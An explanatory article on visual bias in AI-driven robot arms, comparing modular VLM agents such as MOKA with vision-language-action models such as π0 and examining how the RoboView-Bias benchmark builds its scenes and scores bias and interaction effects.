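# Visual bias in robot manipulation: how it is measured and when perception errors cause task failures

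## How does a robot turn camera images into movements?

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics concerned with grasping, carrying and rearranging objects, usually with a jointed arm that ends in a gripper. Many research arms now follow instructions in ordinary language and use cameras to perceive the scene. They are embodied agents, AI systems that perceive a physical or simulated world and act in it through a body. Their success can depend on visible details irrelevant to the task, such as an object's colour or a camera's position. Researchers call this dependence visual bias, and it is hard to understand without some idea of how a robot turns images into movements.

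*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the process as a chain that starts with a physical state *x*, such as where the block lies and whether the gripper holds anything. This state produces an observation *o* = *h*(*x*), which consists of camera images and perhaps readings from the robot's joints. The system turns *o* into an internal representation, and the representation into a movement. It has no access to *x* itself. If someone slides the camera half a metre to the left, the images change, but the block, the box and the movement needed to bring the block to the box stay the same. An ideal system would produce the same movement from either view.

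Robot builders have two main ways to turn *o* into a movement, which we can compare using the instruction "put the block in the yellow box". *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for visual bias, uses such a scene, with a simulated arm, a small solid shape and a yellow box.

### A chain of separate parts

A modular agent plans with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Separate components locate the objects, and a conventional controller moves the arm. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran one such agent, MOKA, on a real Franka arm, with a camera looking straight down at the table.

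MOKA first sends the VLM a photograph of the table and the instruction. The VLM returns a short structured plan that names the object to hold (the block), the object to act on (the yellow box) and the direction of motion. For a longer job, such as moving a pair of glasses aside and then sweeping up crumbs, the plan has one entry per subtask.

The names then go as plain text to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a rectangle around anything in the image that matches a phrase. A segmenter called SAM (Segment Anything Model) tightens each rectangle into an outline of the object. MOKA's software spaces candidate points around each outline, adds one at the centre, labels them all, and lays a five-by-five grid over the picture. From this marked-up photograph, the VLM chooses which point to grasp, which point on the box to aim for, and which grid squares to pass through before and after. Liu and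 colleagues chose this multiple-choice format because VLMs are better at choosing among options than at producing coordinates.

The points chosen so far are positions in a flat image. To convert one into a real position, MOKA looks up its distance in a depth image, then uses the camera's known optics and placement to calculate its location relative to the robot. Points in empty air have no surface to measure, so the VLM supplies their height. Before the arm moves, a conventional robotics program called a grasp sampler uses the block's measured shape to propose 30 ways of gripping it, and MOKA selects the one nearest to the point the VLM chose.

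Perception errors can occur at nearly every one of these steps. The system may select the wrong object. If the VLM describes a pale block in shadow as "grey block", and the detector finds a better match for "grey" elsewhere on the table, every later component will work correctly but on the wrong object. When Liu and colleagues examined MOKA's components for RoboView-Bias, they found that the VLM and the detector do sometimes interpret colours differently. The system may also identify the right object but get its position wrong, because of a bad depth reading or because someone has knocked the camera since its placement was last measured. Or it may be wrong about the state of the scene. MOKA photographs the table at the start of each subtask and then carries out the whole motion, so if the block slips from the gripper halfway to the box, the plan does not change.

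The advantage is that each hand-over leaves a record, so after a failure an engineer can check the name the VLM gave, the rectangle, the outline and the selected point to see where things went wrong. In their own trials of MOKA, Liu and colleagues checked the VLM's answer before the arm moved. They counted a wrong answer as a reasoning failure, and a failed motion after a right answer as an execution failure. Reasoning failures included an arm holding a broom upside down because the VLM had confused the end to grip with the end to sweep with. Execution failures included a cable slipping through the gripper's fingers. These categories are coarse, though. When the gripper narrowly missed a button, they counted it as an execution failure, a category that includes both bad depth readings and clumsy movements.

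MOKA's design does not depend on a particular VLM. The original used OpenAI's GPT-4V. For RoboView-Bias, Liu and colleagues rebuilt MOKA in simulation and ran it with two other VLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. They also tested a much simpler system, SimpleAgent, which consists of one VLM and a simple hand-written rule that turns the VLM's output into an action. They deliberately left out a detector and segmenter to expose the VLM's own perception errors, so no other component can correct the VLM if it is wrong about where the block is. Comparing the two agents gives some idea of what dedicated object-locating components contribute, but does not isolate their effect, because MOKA also has more elaborate motion control.

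### One network from images to movements

The other design, a vision-language-action model (VLA), avoids hand-overs by using a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model with image input that the company had trained to generate robot actions directly. In a VLA, the whole network is the policy, the learned function that maps the robot's observations and instruction to its next movements.

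The VLA in RoboView-Bias is π0, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built it on PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and added an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to produce movements. At each step, π0 receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. It outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, each a list of commands for the joints and the gripper. The action expert uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a sample that resembles its training data through a series of small corrections. π0 starts with a chunk of 50 random actions and corrects it ten times to produce a movement that fits the images and the instruction.

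The robot executes only part of each chunk before computing a new one from fresh images. On arms that accept 20 commands a second, Black and colleagues had it execute 16 actions at a time, so it used new images every 0.8 seconds; on faster robots the interval was half a second. Between these updates, the arm moves without visual feedback. If a block slips from the gripper, it will show up in the next images less than a second later, so π0 has a chance to go back for it, which MOKA lacks in the middle of a subtask.

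π0 acquires its behaviour by learning from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a robot doing a task under the control of a person or a script, and for every moment it holds what the cameras showed and what the arm did next. Training adjusts the network until the actions that it generates from the recorded images come close to the recorded actions. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, from 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks, along with public datasets. They then trained the model further on smaller, cleaner sets for particular jobs, from 5 hours of recordings for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest.

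For RoboView-Bias, Liu and colleagues took a public version of π0 and trained it further on 350 demonstrations generated by a script in the simulator. They varied the task context (the block's starting position, its shape and the wording of the instruction) but deliberately did not randomise the visual factors that the benchmark would later test. MOKA and SimpleAgent had no such training on the task. They combine off-the-shelf VLMs with prompts and ordinary code.

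A VLA can make the same mistakes as a modular agent, such as going for the wrong block, reaching to one side of the right one, or carrying an empty gripper to the box as though it held the block. But it has no intermediate step where someone could catch the mistake. In π0, images, words, joint angles and actions all occupy slots in one long sequence, and the network computes outputs for them together. Black and colleagues use only the outputs in the 50 action slots, so the network doesn't produce a rectangle around the block, its name or its coordinates. If the arm closes its gripper five centimetres to the left of the block, the log contains only the input images and the output commands, and nobody can tell from these whether the network misplaced the block or located it correctly and moved badly.

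A VLA may well represent the positions of objects internally. *ProbeAct* (2026) trained a second, much smaller network to estimate these positions from the activity in one intermediate layer of a VLA. Such a probe can show that a layer carries information about position, but not that the policy uses that information when it moves the arm, and the probe may make errors of its own. *VLA-Trace* (2026) starts from the premise that the internal mechanisms "remain poorly understood". It instead cuts chosen connections between image, text and action inside the network and examines how the behaviour changes.

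Some VLAs produce readable intermediate output. A survey, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), calls most of these models black boxes but lists exceptions, including ECoT, which writes out its reasoning step by step in text that a user can correct, and CoT-VLA, which generates an image of the next intermediate goal. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company's later π0.7 still pairs a language model with an action expert, but also uses written subtasks and images of intermediate goals, which a second model generates while the robot runs. These outputs make the plan easier to read, but they don't report where the network currently estimates the block to be.

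π0 is thus no longer its maker's newest model, though it is one that outsiders can download and study. In Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company offers its latest models through a hosted service, where customers upload data and run the trained model remotely. A probe of the ProbeAct kind needs the network's internal activity, and a service that returns only movements would not supply it.

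### What the cameras contribute

Most of these robots have two kinds of camera. A fixed third-person camera stands beside or above the table and shows the whole scene, although the arm can block its view. A wrist camera is mounted on the arm just behind the gripper, so its view shifts with every movement and the block looks larger as the gripper comes down. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, a set of stress tests for VLAs, say the wrist view provides close-range cues about shape and contact that stay fairly stable when the lighting changes. In RoboView-Bias, π0 has one camera of each kind, at the gripper and at the top left of the workspace. The original MOKA plans using only its overhead camera.

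A camera's pose is its position and orientation relative to the robot and the scene, each described by three numbers. Fei and colleagues change the viewpoint by altering the pose and field of view of the third-person camera. The wrist camera stays in the same place on the arm, so a policy that uses both cameras still has one familiar view.

MOKA uses the camera's pose as an explicit input when it converts pixels to positions. If someone moves the camera and updates the pose, the conversion remains correct, even if the new angle makes the block harder for the VLM or the detector to recognise. π0 receives images, words and joint angles, but not the camera's pose. Any relation it has learned between points in the image and places on the table is based on the camera positions used in the demonstrations.

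### Counting successes

Nearly every result on these systems is based on the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. An attempt usually scores one or zero, but Black and colleagues give partial credit on most of their tasks, so a robot that sorts half the dishes on a table scores 0.5. An average of these scores differs from a success rate because 0.5 could come from a robot that always does half the task, or from one that completes it in half its attempts and scores zero on the rest.

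Trials on a real arm are slow, and papers tend to report few of them. Black and colleagues ran 10 per task for most comparisons. Liu and colleagues also ran 10 for each MOKA subtask, with a person judging whether the arm had succeeded. With so few trials, chance can change the measured success rate a lot. An agent that truly succeeds 70% of the time will usually score between 50% and 90% in ten attempts, and will fall outside that range in about one in thirteen such tests.

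Simulators make it practical to run more trials. They also let researchers repeat a trial with the same block in the same place and only its colour changed, which is almost impossible on a real table. RoboView-Bias runs entirely in simulation, with at least five attempts at every combination of settings. However, rendered images and simulated contact only approximate real images and contact, and Liu and colleagues do not settle how well RoboView-Bias's scores match the behaviour of physical robots.

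In either setting, the success rate records only the outcome, not its cause. An arm scores zero if it misses the block because the network got the block's position wrong, but also if it finds the block and then drops it.

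## What is visual bias, and how does it differ from a lack of robustness?

A policy has visual bias when its success or choices depend systematically on a visual factor that is irrelevant to the task, in a scene that stays clear enough for the task to be solved. A visual factor is one visible attribute that a test varies, such as object colour, lighting or camera pose. A single failed attempt can't reveal visual bias, because bias only shows up when we compare conditions, such as red blocks with grey ones.

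We can decide whether a factor is irrelevant using a test from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025). The test compares what an expert policy, one that succeeds at the task, would do before and after a change. If the images change but the expert's actions don't, the change is purely visual. Repainting the block is purely visual. Enlarging the block or moving it across the table isn't, because the expert may have to open the gripper wider or reach to a different place.

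The scene must also stay solvable, meaning the robot's inputs still contain the information the task requires. Liu and colleagues screened the RoboView-Bias scenes to make sure a person could clearly identify the block and the box. And the effect must be systematic. If the robot fails more often with grey blocks in one set of attempts, it should tend to fail more often with them in the next.

International standards on AI use "bias" in a similar but broader way. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) gives the definition as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". The definition covers coloured blocks as well as job applicants, but it doesn't require the difference to be irrelevant to the task.

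### Uneven success and attribute pull

Visual bias takes two forms. The first is uneven success, where the robot completes the same task less often under some values of a visual factor, such as colour, than under others. The agents in RoboView-Bias, for example, had lower success rates with grey and white blocks than with strongly coloured ones. The second is attribute pull, where an irrelevant attribute affects which object the robot chooses. For example, the arm goes to the red object whether someone asks for the cup, the spoon or the block.

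A high success rate can hide attribute pull, since a policy that always goes to the red object will score 100% if the target is always red. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, warns of this problem in scenes where the target stands out or is the only feasible choice. One check is to keep the scene fixed and change only the instruction. In such a test on 100 scenes, π0.5, a successor to π0, lifted the original target in 48% of scenes and the newly named object in 53%. If the policy had been drawn to the original target regardless of the instruction, success with the new one should have fallen.

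*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) found strong visual bias in the same model under other conditions. The study placed VLAs in scenes from their training but instructed them to do a different task that was equally possible there. In one group of tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 39% of attempts and the object from the original training task in 61%. Removing the training-task object, which the new task didn't involve, doubled average success across three VLAs from 20% to 40%. Its removal may also have made the target easier to reach, but this doesn't explain why π0.5's grasps still centred on the training-task object when there was no instruction.

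An arm can go to the wrong object because it is returning to a remembered location, rather than because of how the object looks. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six VLAs in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, and so on the wrong object. From that result alone, the error could be mistaken for a response to the wrong object's colour. In further tests on the π family of models, changing the instruction sent the arm to where the newly named object had been in training, which showed that the instruction was selecting a remembered location. A test therefore has to move the objects as well as change the request to establish attribute pull.

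Some researchers measure which of two cues wins when they conflict. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six policies on data in which colour and shape always went together, so that every star was blue and every cup red. They then asked for a "blue cup" when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. An AI model judged from video which cue the arm had followed, and the researchers calculated

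(*N*<sub>colour</sub> − *N*<sub>shape</sub>) / (*N*<sub>colour</sub> + *N*<sub>shape</sub>),

where each *N* is the number of attempts that followed that cue. Colour won for all six policies. π0.5 scored 57%, which means it followed colour in about 79% of the attempts counted, while OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, scored 17.5%, or about 59%. However, the request was impossible, and it named a colour, so the test doesn't meet the definition of visual bias. It measures a preference that might cause attribute pull in a solvable scene.

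Such scores are also a poor measure of how often the preference decides behaviour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examines a similar test in image recognition, whose 1,280 pictures combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. The score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A model that gave 960 shape answers and 320 texture answers would score 75%, and so would a model that gave three shape answers, one texture answer and 1,276 answers that matched neither.

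### Why equal averages can hide bias

Suppose we test four policies on blocks of five colours, with enough attempts at each colour that chance has little effect on the results. Red is the reference condition. The table shows the success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the standard deviation across colours divided by the mean.

| Policy | Red | Yellow | Blue | Grey | White | Mean | Standard deviation / mean |
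|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 82% |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 22% |
| D, with a worn gripper | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0% |

Although A and B have the same average success rate, A's owner can try again after a failure, and three independent attempts will produce at least one success about 94% of the time. B will never move a grey block, however many times its owner tries.

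The last column measures this difference. B's success rates lie 40, 40, 40, 60 and 60 points from its mean of 60%. The squares of these distances average 2,400. The square root of 2,400 is about 49, and dividing that by the mean gives 82%. (Software that divides the sum of squares by four instead of five gives 91%.) RoboView-Bias uses this kind of ratio for its bias coefficient.

Robustness is how much of its reference performance a policy keeps when its inputs or surroundings change. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, defines it as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues measure the drop from the success rate in the unchanged scene. B also does badly by this measure, because a change from red to grey lowers its success rate by 100 points.

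Policy C is biased because its success depends on colour, even though its reference score of 60% is its lowest and changing the colour never reduces it. Similarly, agents in RoboView-Bias sometimes did better from an altered camera position than from the original one. A measure that counts only losses would miss this variation.

Policy D shows the converse. With a new gripper, it succeeded 90% of the time with every colour, but the pads have worn smooth and half of those blocks now slip out. Its success rate has halved for every colour, so it still has no colour bias. A smear on the camera lens could also halve success for every colour. Colour bias would still be zero, but if the images remained clear enough to use, the policy would have a bias with respect to image sharpness. A claim of visual bias therefore has to name the visual factor involved.

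Visual bias can make a policy look robust. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed 69% of standard tasks with no instruction, compared with 97% with one. A policy that relies this heavily on the scene could look robust to language in a test that only rewords the instructions.

### Hard cases for the definition

If a tin hides the block from every camera, failure to find the block isn't visual bias, because the images never showed where it was. Partial occlusion is harder to classify. Gao and colleagues group it with changes of camera pose, which makes sense in a taxonomy of generalisation because the required movement stays the same. Whether a failure under partial occlusion counts as visual bias depends on how much the robot can still see. If the tin covers only a corner of the block and a person can still identify the block easily, the failure counts as visual bias. If the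 tin blocks the view of the fixed camera but not the wrist camera, the task may still be solvable, so we have to consider all of the robot's inputs together.

Scenes can also be solvable but unequally difficult. A grey block on a grey table has less contrast than a red one, for people as well as cameras. If a policy does worse with the grey block, its dependence on colour meets the definition of visual bias, but the low contrast is part of the cause. Repeating the test on tables of different colours would help show how much of the difference is due to contrast.

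When an instruction names a colour, that colour is relevant to the task. If someone asks for the red block, the robot should go to the red block, and repainting it grey changes the task unless the instruction changes too. Gao and colleagues have a separate category for this paired change, in which the object's appearance and the wording change but the movement doesn't. A policy might still succeed unevenly, picking up the red block in 95% of attempts when asked for red but the grey one in only 50% when asked for grey. This difference is harder to attribute to vision, because the policy may have learned the word "grey" less well.

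If a policy always fails, the mean and standard deviation of its success rate are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. In RoboView-Bias, SimpleAgent with GPT-4o never succeeded under small camera rotations, so Liu and colleagues reported its bias as "N/A". Such a policy can still be biased. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 1% of attempts at one group of new requests. They also recorded that the gripper touched the requested object in 7% of attempts but the training-task object in 85%, a strong bias that the success rate alone would not have shown.

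Random error can also make success rates look uneven. If policy A made only ten attempts with each colour, the standard deviation divided by the mean would average about 22%, as high as C's true value. With 100 attempts per colour, it would average about 7%. Repeating the test helps separate chance from bias, since a colour that did badly by luck is no more likely than the others to do badly again. Researchers can also compare a policy's choices with random selection. In *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), policies moved the same object under every instruction from 68% of starting states, compared with 33% for a random chooser.

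### Is visual bias just a gap in the training data?

"Bias" may seem to be just another name for a failure to generalise. Gao and colleagues note that researchers often use "generalisation" to mean performance outside a policy's training distribution, the range of situations that its training data cover. If the demonstrations contain red blocks but no grey ones, a policy that fails with grey blocks has failed to generalise, and the obvious remedy is to record some demonstrations with grey blocks.

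This diagnosis will often be right. Fang and colleagues attribute the pull they found largely to datasets that demonstrate only a few of the tasks possible in each scene. But a gap in the data can cause visual bias, which is a pattern in behaviour, so the same case can involve both. NIST likewise lists unrepresentative samples as a common source of statistical bias.

A policy can also do worse with grey than with blue when both are missing from its training data, so their absence can't by itself explain the difference. In RoboView-Bias, almost every colour tested was absent from π0's additional training, yet success still varied among them. Earlier training might explain this, perhaps because it included more brightly coloured objects than grey ones. But it is hard to establish what counts as new to a policy trained on a very large dataset, which Gao and colleagues cite as a reason to define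 changes relative to a chosen base task. We can compare red with grey in the same way, without knowing everything the policy has seen.

A system can perform better on some classes than others even when it sees each equally often in training. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports results for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with equal numbers of training images per class. With ordinary training, the classifier correctly identified 91.4% of automobiles but only 62.5% of cats. The analogy with robots is imperfect, because the class is the answer the classifier has to give, and cats may be harder to recognise. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to robotics, colour and shape always went together in the training data. Both cues therefore predicted the right object equally well, but all six policies still favoured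 colour. The policies' earlier training may have contributed to that preference. A more direct test would give a policy equal numbers of demonstrations with each colour and then compare its success rates across colours.

The objection affects how we should read a benchmark's scores. Some of the bias that Liu and colleagues measured in π0 may come from the lack of visual variation in its additional training, and a version trained with many colours and camera positions might score quite differently.

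## How does RoboView-Bias isolate and score a visual bias?

To test whether a visual factor such as colour affects a robot's success, RoboView-Bias varies that factor in simulation and keeps everything else fixed. It then summarises the success rates in two scores. The bias coefficient measures how unevenly a policy succeeds across the values of one factor. The interaction effect coefficient measures how much that unevenness changes when a second factor, such as camera pose, also varies.

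### One task and four visual factors

The benchmark's only task is to grasp the block. Liu and colleagues say they chose a single, basic task because even one task produces a huge number of combinations to test, and because a basic skill gives less of an advantage to agents that happen to be good at particular jobs. The scores therefore apply to grasping, and other skills, such as pushing, are left to future work. The scene has no second block to draw the arm away from the first, so the benchmark measures uneven success and is poorly suited to detecting attribute pull.

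| Visual factor | Number of values | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 141 | The block takes each colour on a list of named HTML colours |
| Camera pose | 21 | Three concentric rings of seven cameras look down on the workspace from in front of the arm |
| Camera rotation | 9 | The original view, plus eight in which the camera turns sideways (yaw) or tilts (pitch) by up to 6 degrees |
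| Camera distance | 9 | The original position, plus eight steps backwards of 0.05 simulator units each |

The last two factors are small disturbances like those a knock or a loose bracket might cause. A 6-degree turn moves the centre of the view by about 10 centimetres at one metre. The 21 orbital poses are much larger changes, since they show the table from different sides.

RoboView-Bias varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at a baseline value. The camera tests all use a red block, which is the baseline colour, and the colour tests all use the standard camera. The agents generally did well with red, so their sensitivity to the camera might look different with a grey block.

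The choice of colours also affects the score. The named HTML colours are not evenly spaced and include many pale tints, such as ivory, linen and snow. Each name counts equally, so a policy that fails with pale blocks will score worse on this list than on one with fewer pale tints.

### Varying one factor or many

Robotics researchers more often vary many things at once, a technique called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate objects in real photographs, using only simulated images of those objects. For every training image, they randomised the lights, the camera's position and angle, the number of irrelevant objects on the table, and the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot. They reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, the real world would look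 like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) still uses the technique. Its recipe includes clutter from a library of 731 objects, 11,000 background textures, random lighting, small changes in table height and camera shifts of up to a centimetre.

This variety helps in training, but it makes individual failures hard to explain. If a robot fails when the block is grey, the light is dim and the camera has moved, we can't tell from that attempt which change mattered.

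RoboVerse, the simulation platform on which Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, has its own generalisation test. According to RoboVerse's *Benchmark Overview*, it applies randomisation options automatically to any task. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) uses the platform's four levels. The first randomises object positions, the second adds backgrounds, the third adds lighting and the fourth adds camera viewpoint. A drop in success from the third level to the fourth shows the effect of camera changes when the other three factors also vary, but not their effect alone.

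Liu and colleagues instead wrote software that works through lists of values to generate specified combinations. They argue that sampling many factors together makes their effects difficult to separate. This is much less true of a large set of attempts than of a handful. If a simulator picks the colour independently of the camera, red and grey blocks will appear under roughly the same mix of cameras over many attempts, so the difference between their success rates will estimate the average effect of colour.

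In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) show that a test can vary several factors together and still be informative, even on a physical robot. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint in 2,331 trials across three tasks. They then fitted statistical models that predict a policy's score for any combination of the three factors, including untested ones. They also used the models to help choose the next trial, picking a combination whose predicted score was still uncertain. With a limit of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing at random.

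Changing one factor at a time allows a direct comparison, because the red and grey blocks lie in the same place under the same camera. However, it tests only conditions that differ from the baseline in one factor. If a policy has trouble with grey blocks only when the camera is directly overhead, the main colour test will miss the problem. The interaction test varies colour and camera pose together, so it can catch some of these problems.

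### Building the contexts

A difference in results between red and grey might be specific to one position on the table. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat each visual test in several contexts, varying the block's starting position (four options), its shape (four) and the wording of the instruction (three versions with the same meaning).

Combining every position, shape and wording would give 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 contexts. To save computing time, RoboView-Bias starts from a baseline context and changes one thing at a time. This gives four contexts that differ in position, four that differ in shape and three that differ in wording. The baseline appears in all three groups, so there are 4 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 9 distinct contexts. This method misses any problem that arises only when an unusual shape lies in an unusual position.

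The four visual factors have 180 values in total, which makes 1,620 task instances across nine contexts. Liu and colleagues report 2,127 instances and don't itemise them. Judging by their published success rates, some of the difference probably comes from testing the camera factors in 11 contexts. For example, π0 succeeded in 30.22% of its attempts across the 21 orbital poses. At five attempts per instance, 11 contexts would mean 1,155 attempts, and 349 successes would give that rate. Nine contexts would mean 945 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 945 rounds to 30.22%. All 15 success rates published for the three camera factors fit 11 contexts, while ten of them don't fit nine. The evidence from the colour success rates is less clear.

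The most likely explanation is that the software kept the baseline in each of the three lists and so ran it three times. That would make 180 × 11 = 1,980 instances. The other 147 would match an interaction test with 21 camera poses and seven colours, though Liu and colleagues don't confirm this. If the baseline context did run three times, it makes up three elevenths of each average, when it should make up one ninth.

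### Checking that the scenes are clear

To keep the scenes solvable, Liu and colleagues screened the instances in two stages. In the first stage, GPT-4o checked whether each image contained a small solid shape, whether it contained a yellow box, and whether a person could clearly identify both. An image passed only if all three answers were yes. When more than 5% of the instances failed, the researchers adjusted the scenes, for example by moving the block, or dropped the variation that caused the failures, and repeated the check until more than 95% passed.

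In the second stage, people review all the candidates, and the process returns to the first stage unless more than 95% pass the human review as well. Screening revealed that the solid blocks looked like flat shapes from some camera angles, so the researchers adjusted those viewpoints by hand.

This check is weakened because GPT-4o helps decide which scenes are clear, though it is also one of the VLMs being tested for visual errors. If GPT-4o misses a white block on a pale table that a person would spot at once, it flags the scene as unclear, and the researchers move the block or drop the variation. The benchmark then loses a scene that would have exposed GPT-4o's error. Human reviewers can reject an unclear scene that GPT-4o passed, but they can't restore a clear one that was changed before they saw it. This probably makes agents using GPT-4o look less biased than they are, which would skew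 comparisons with agents using Qwen-VL-Max.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is, but VLMs do make colour-related mistakes that people don't. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on questions about colour and found that people outperformed them. GPT-4o was one of the two best models. In one part of the test, each of 493 images was recoloured in nine ways, and the models were asked questions whose answers didn't depend on colour. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, answered correctly for the original and all nine variants in only 74% of cases.

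Dull and intermediate colours seem especially difficult. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked six open models to name the colours of plain chips. On 111 strongly coloured, typical examples, the models' answers matched human names 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 chips, accuracy fell to between 64% and 83%. Part of this drop may come from a change in scoring, because the researchers scored the full set against mathematical models of colour naming. The evidence is also indirect, because these VLMs are much smaller than GPT-4o and the RoboView-Bias prompt doesn't require GPT-4o to name the block's colour. Still, it gives some reason to worry about the pale and greyish names on the HTML list.

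The 95% threshold leaves a second gap because it applies to a whole batch. Up to 5% of the instances could remain unclear unless the researchers removed them afterwards. If those instances all involved the same seven colours (about 5% of the 141), a robot's failures with those colours would raise its bias coefficient, even though they wouldn't meet the definition of bias.

Researchers can answer part of the question with a simulator, without a VLM. To measure how well a robot recovers from a blocked view, *Recovering the View* (2026) renders the same scene from the same camera with and without the obstacle, and compares how many of the target's pixels are visible. Researchers could use a count like this to detect a hidden block, but they would also have to measure the contrast between the block and its surroundings to detect when a grey block blends into a grey table.

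### Calculating the bias coefficient

Let SR(*v*, *c*) be the success rate with visual value *v* in context *c*, for example with a grey block in the baseline context. With five attempts per instance, it can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. For a visual factor *V*, Liu and colleagues first calculate the coefficient of variation within each context:

CV(*V* | *c*) = SD<sub>*v*</sub>[SR(*v*, *c*)] / (mean<sub>*v*</sub>[SR(*v*, *c*)] + ε)

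SD stands for the standard deviation, and the subscript *v* means that we take it, like the mean, across all the values of the factor. The small constant ε keeps the fraction from blowing up when the mean is close to zero. The bias coefficient is the average of these ratios over all contexts:

bias coefficient of *V* = mean<sub>*c*</sub>[CV(*V* | *c*)]

RoboView-Bias calculates the ratio within each context before averaging, so the score doesn't mix variation between colours with variation between contexts. If one corner of the table is hard to reach, the arm will fail there more often with every colour. This lowers the mean success rate in that context, but the ratio still compares colours in the same corner.

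In a hypothetical test with only two colours, a policy succeeds with 90% of red blocks and 60% of grey ones in the baseline context. The mean is 75% and each rate lies 15 points from it, so the standard deviation is 15 points. Ignoring ε, the coefficient of variation is 15 / 75 = 20%. In a second context, with the block in another position, the policy succeeds with 80% of red blocks and 20% of grey ones. The mean is now 50%, the standard deviation is 30 points and the coefficient of variation is 60%. The bias coefficient is the average of the two coefficients of variation, 40%.

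If we add a third context in which the policy always fails, the ε makes the formula give 0 / ε = 0 there instead of an undefined ratio. The bias coefficient then falls from 40% to about 27%, and the policy looks less biased because it fails completely in one context. Liu and colleagues use "N/A" for an agent that fails throughout a test, but they give no rule for one that fails throughout a single context. This effect is one reason to read each bias coefficient alongside the success rate, which they also report.

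### Calculating the interaction effect coefficient

For the second score, Liu and colleagues vary colour and camera pose together. Testing every combination in every context would have taken too much computing, so they use one fixed context and make ten attempts at each combination. The invented example below has two colours and two cameras. It keeps the earlier baseline rates for the front camera and adds a high camera. The entries are success rates in per cent, except for the coefficients of variation in the last row and column.

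| | Red block | Grey block | Mean | SD | CV across colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 90 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| High camera | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 60 | 35 | | | |
| SD | 30 | 25 | | | |
| CV across cameras | 50% | 71% | | | |

The last column shows that the colour bias is 20% from the front camera and 50% from the high one. The interaction effect coefficient (IEC) is the relative spread of these figures. In general, for the bias from factor *V* as a second factor *W* changes, it is

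IEC(*V*; *W*) = mean<sub>*c*</sub>( SD<sub>*w*</sub>[CV(*V* | *w*, *c*)] / mean<sub>*w*</sub>[CV(*V* | *w*, *c*)] )

where *w* runs through the values of the second factor. With a single context, the outer average drops out. In the example, 20% and 50% have a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 15 points, so IEC(colour; camera) is 15 / 35, or about 43%.

The same calculation can measure how much colour changes the camera bias, which is 50% with red blocks and 71% with grey ones. The mean is about 61% and the standard deviation about 11 points, so IEC(camera; colour) is about 18%. The camera changes the colour bias more than colour changes the camera bias. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of asymmetry when they write that viewpoint amplifies colour bias more than the reverse.

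A change of camera can register as amplifying colour bias simply because it makes the task harder. In the example, the gap between red and grey is 30 points from the front camera and only 20 points from the high one, so colour matters less from the high camera in absolute terms. The coefficient of variation still rises, because average success falls from 75% to 20% and the gap becomes larger relative to that average. The IEC also doesn't show which view has the greater bias. It would be the same 43% if the two cameras swapped results, so we have to check the table.

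Complete failures also distort this score, but in the opposite direction from the bias coefficient. Suppose we add a third camera from which the policy never succeeds with either colour. The formula gives a colour bias of zero for that camera, so the three values are 20%, 50% and 0%. IEC(colour; camera) then rises from 43% to 88%, although the new camera provides no information about colour bias. This could easily happen in practice, since Liu and colleagues found that every agent failed completely from some camera poses.

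## What did RoboView-Bias find, and do its numbers hold up?

Liu and colleagues draw three main conclusions from RoboView-Bias. All the agents they tested were visually biased, and camera viewpoint produced the largest bias. All of them did better with strongly coloured blocks than with grey or white ones. Changing the viewpoint altered colour bias more than changing the colour altered viewpoint bias.

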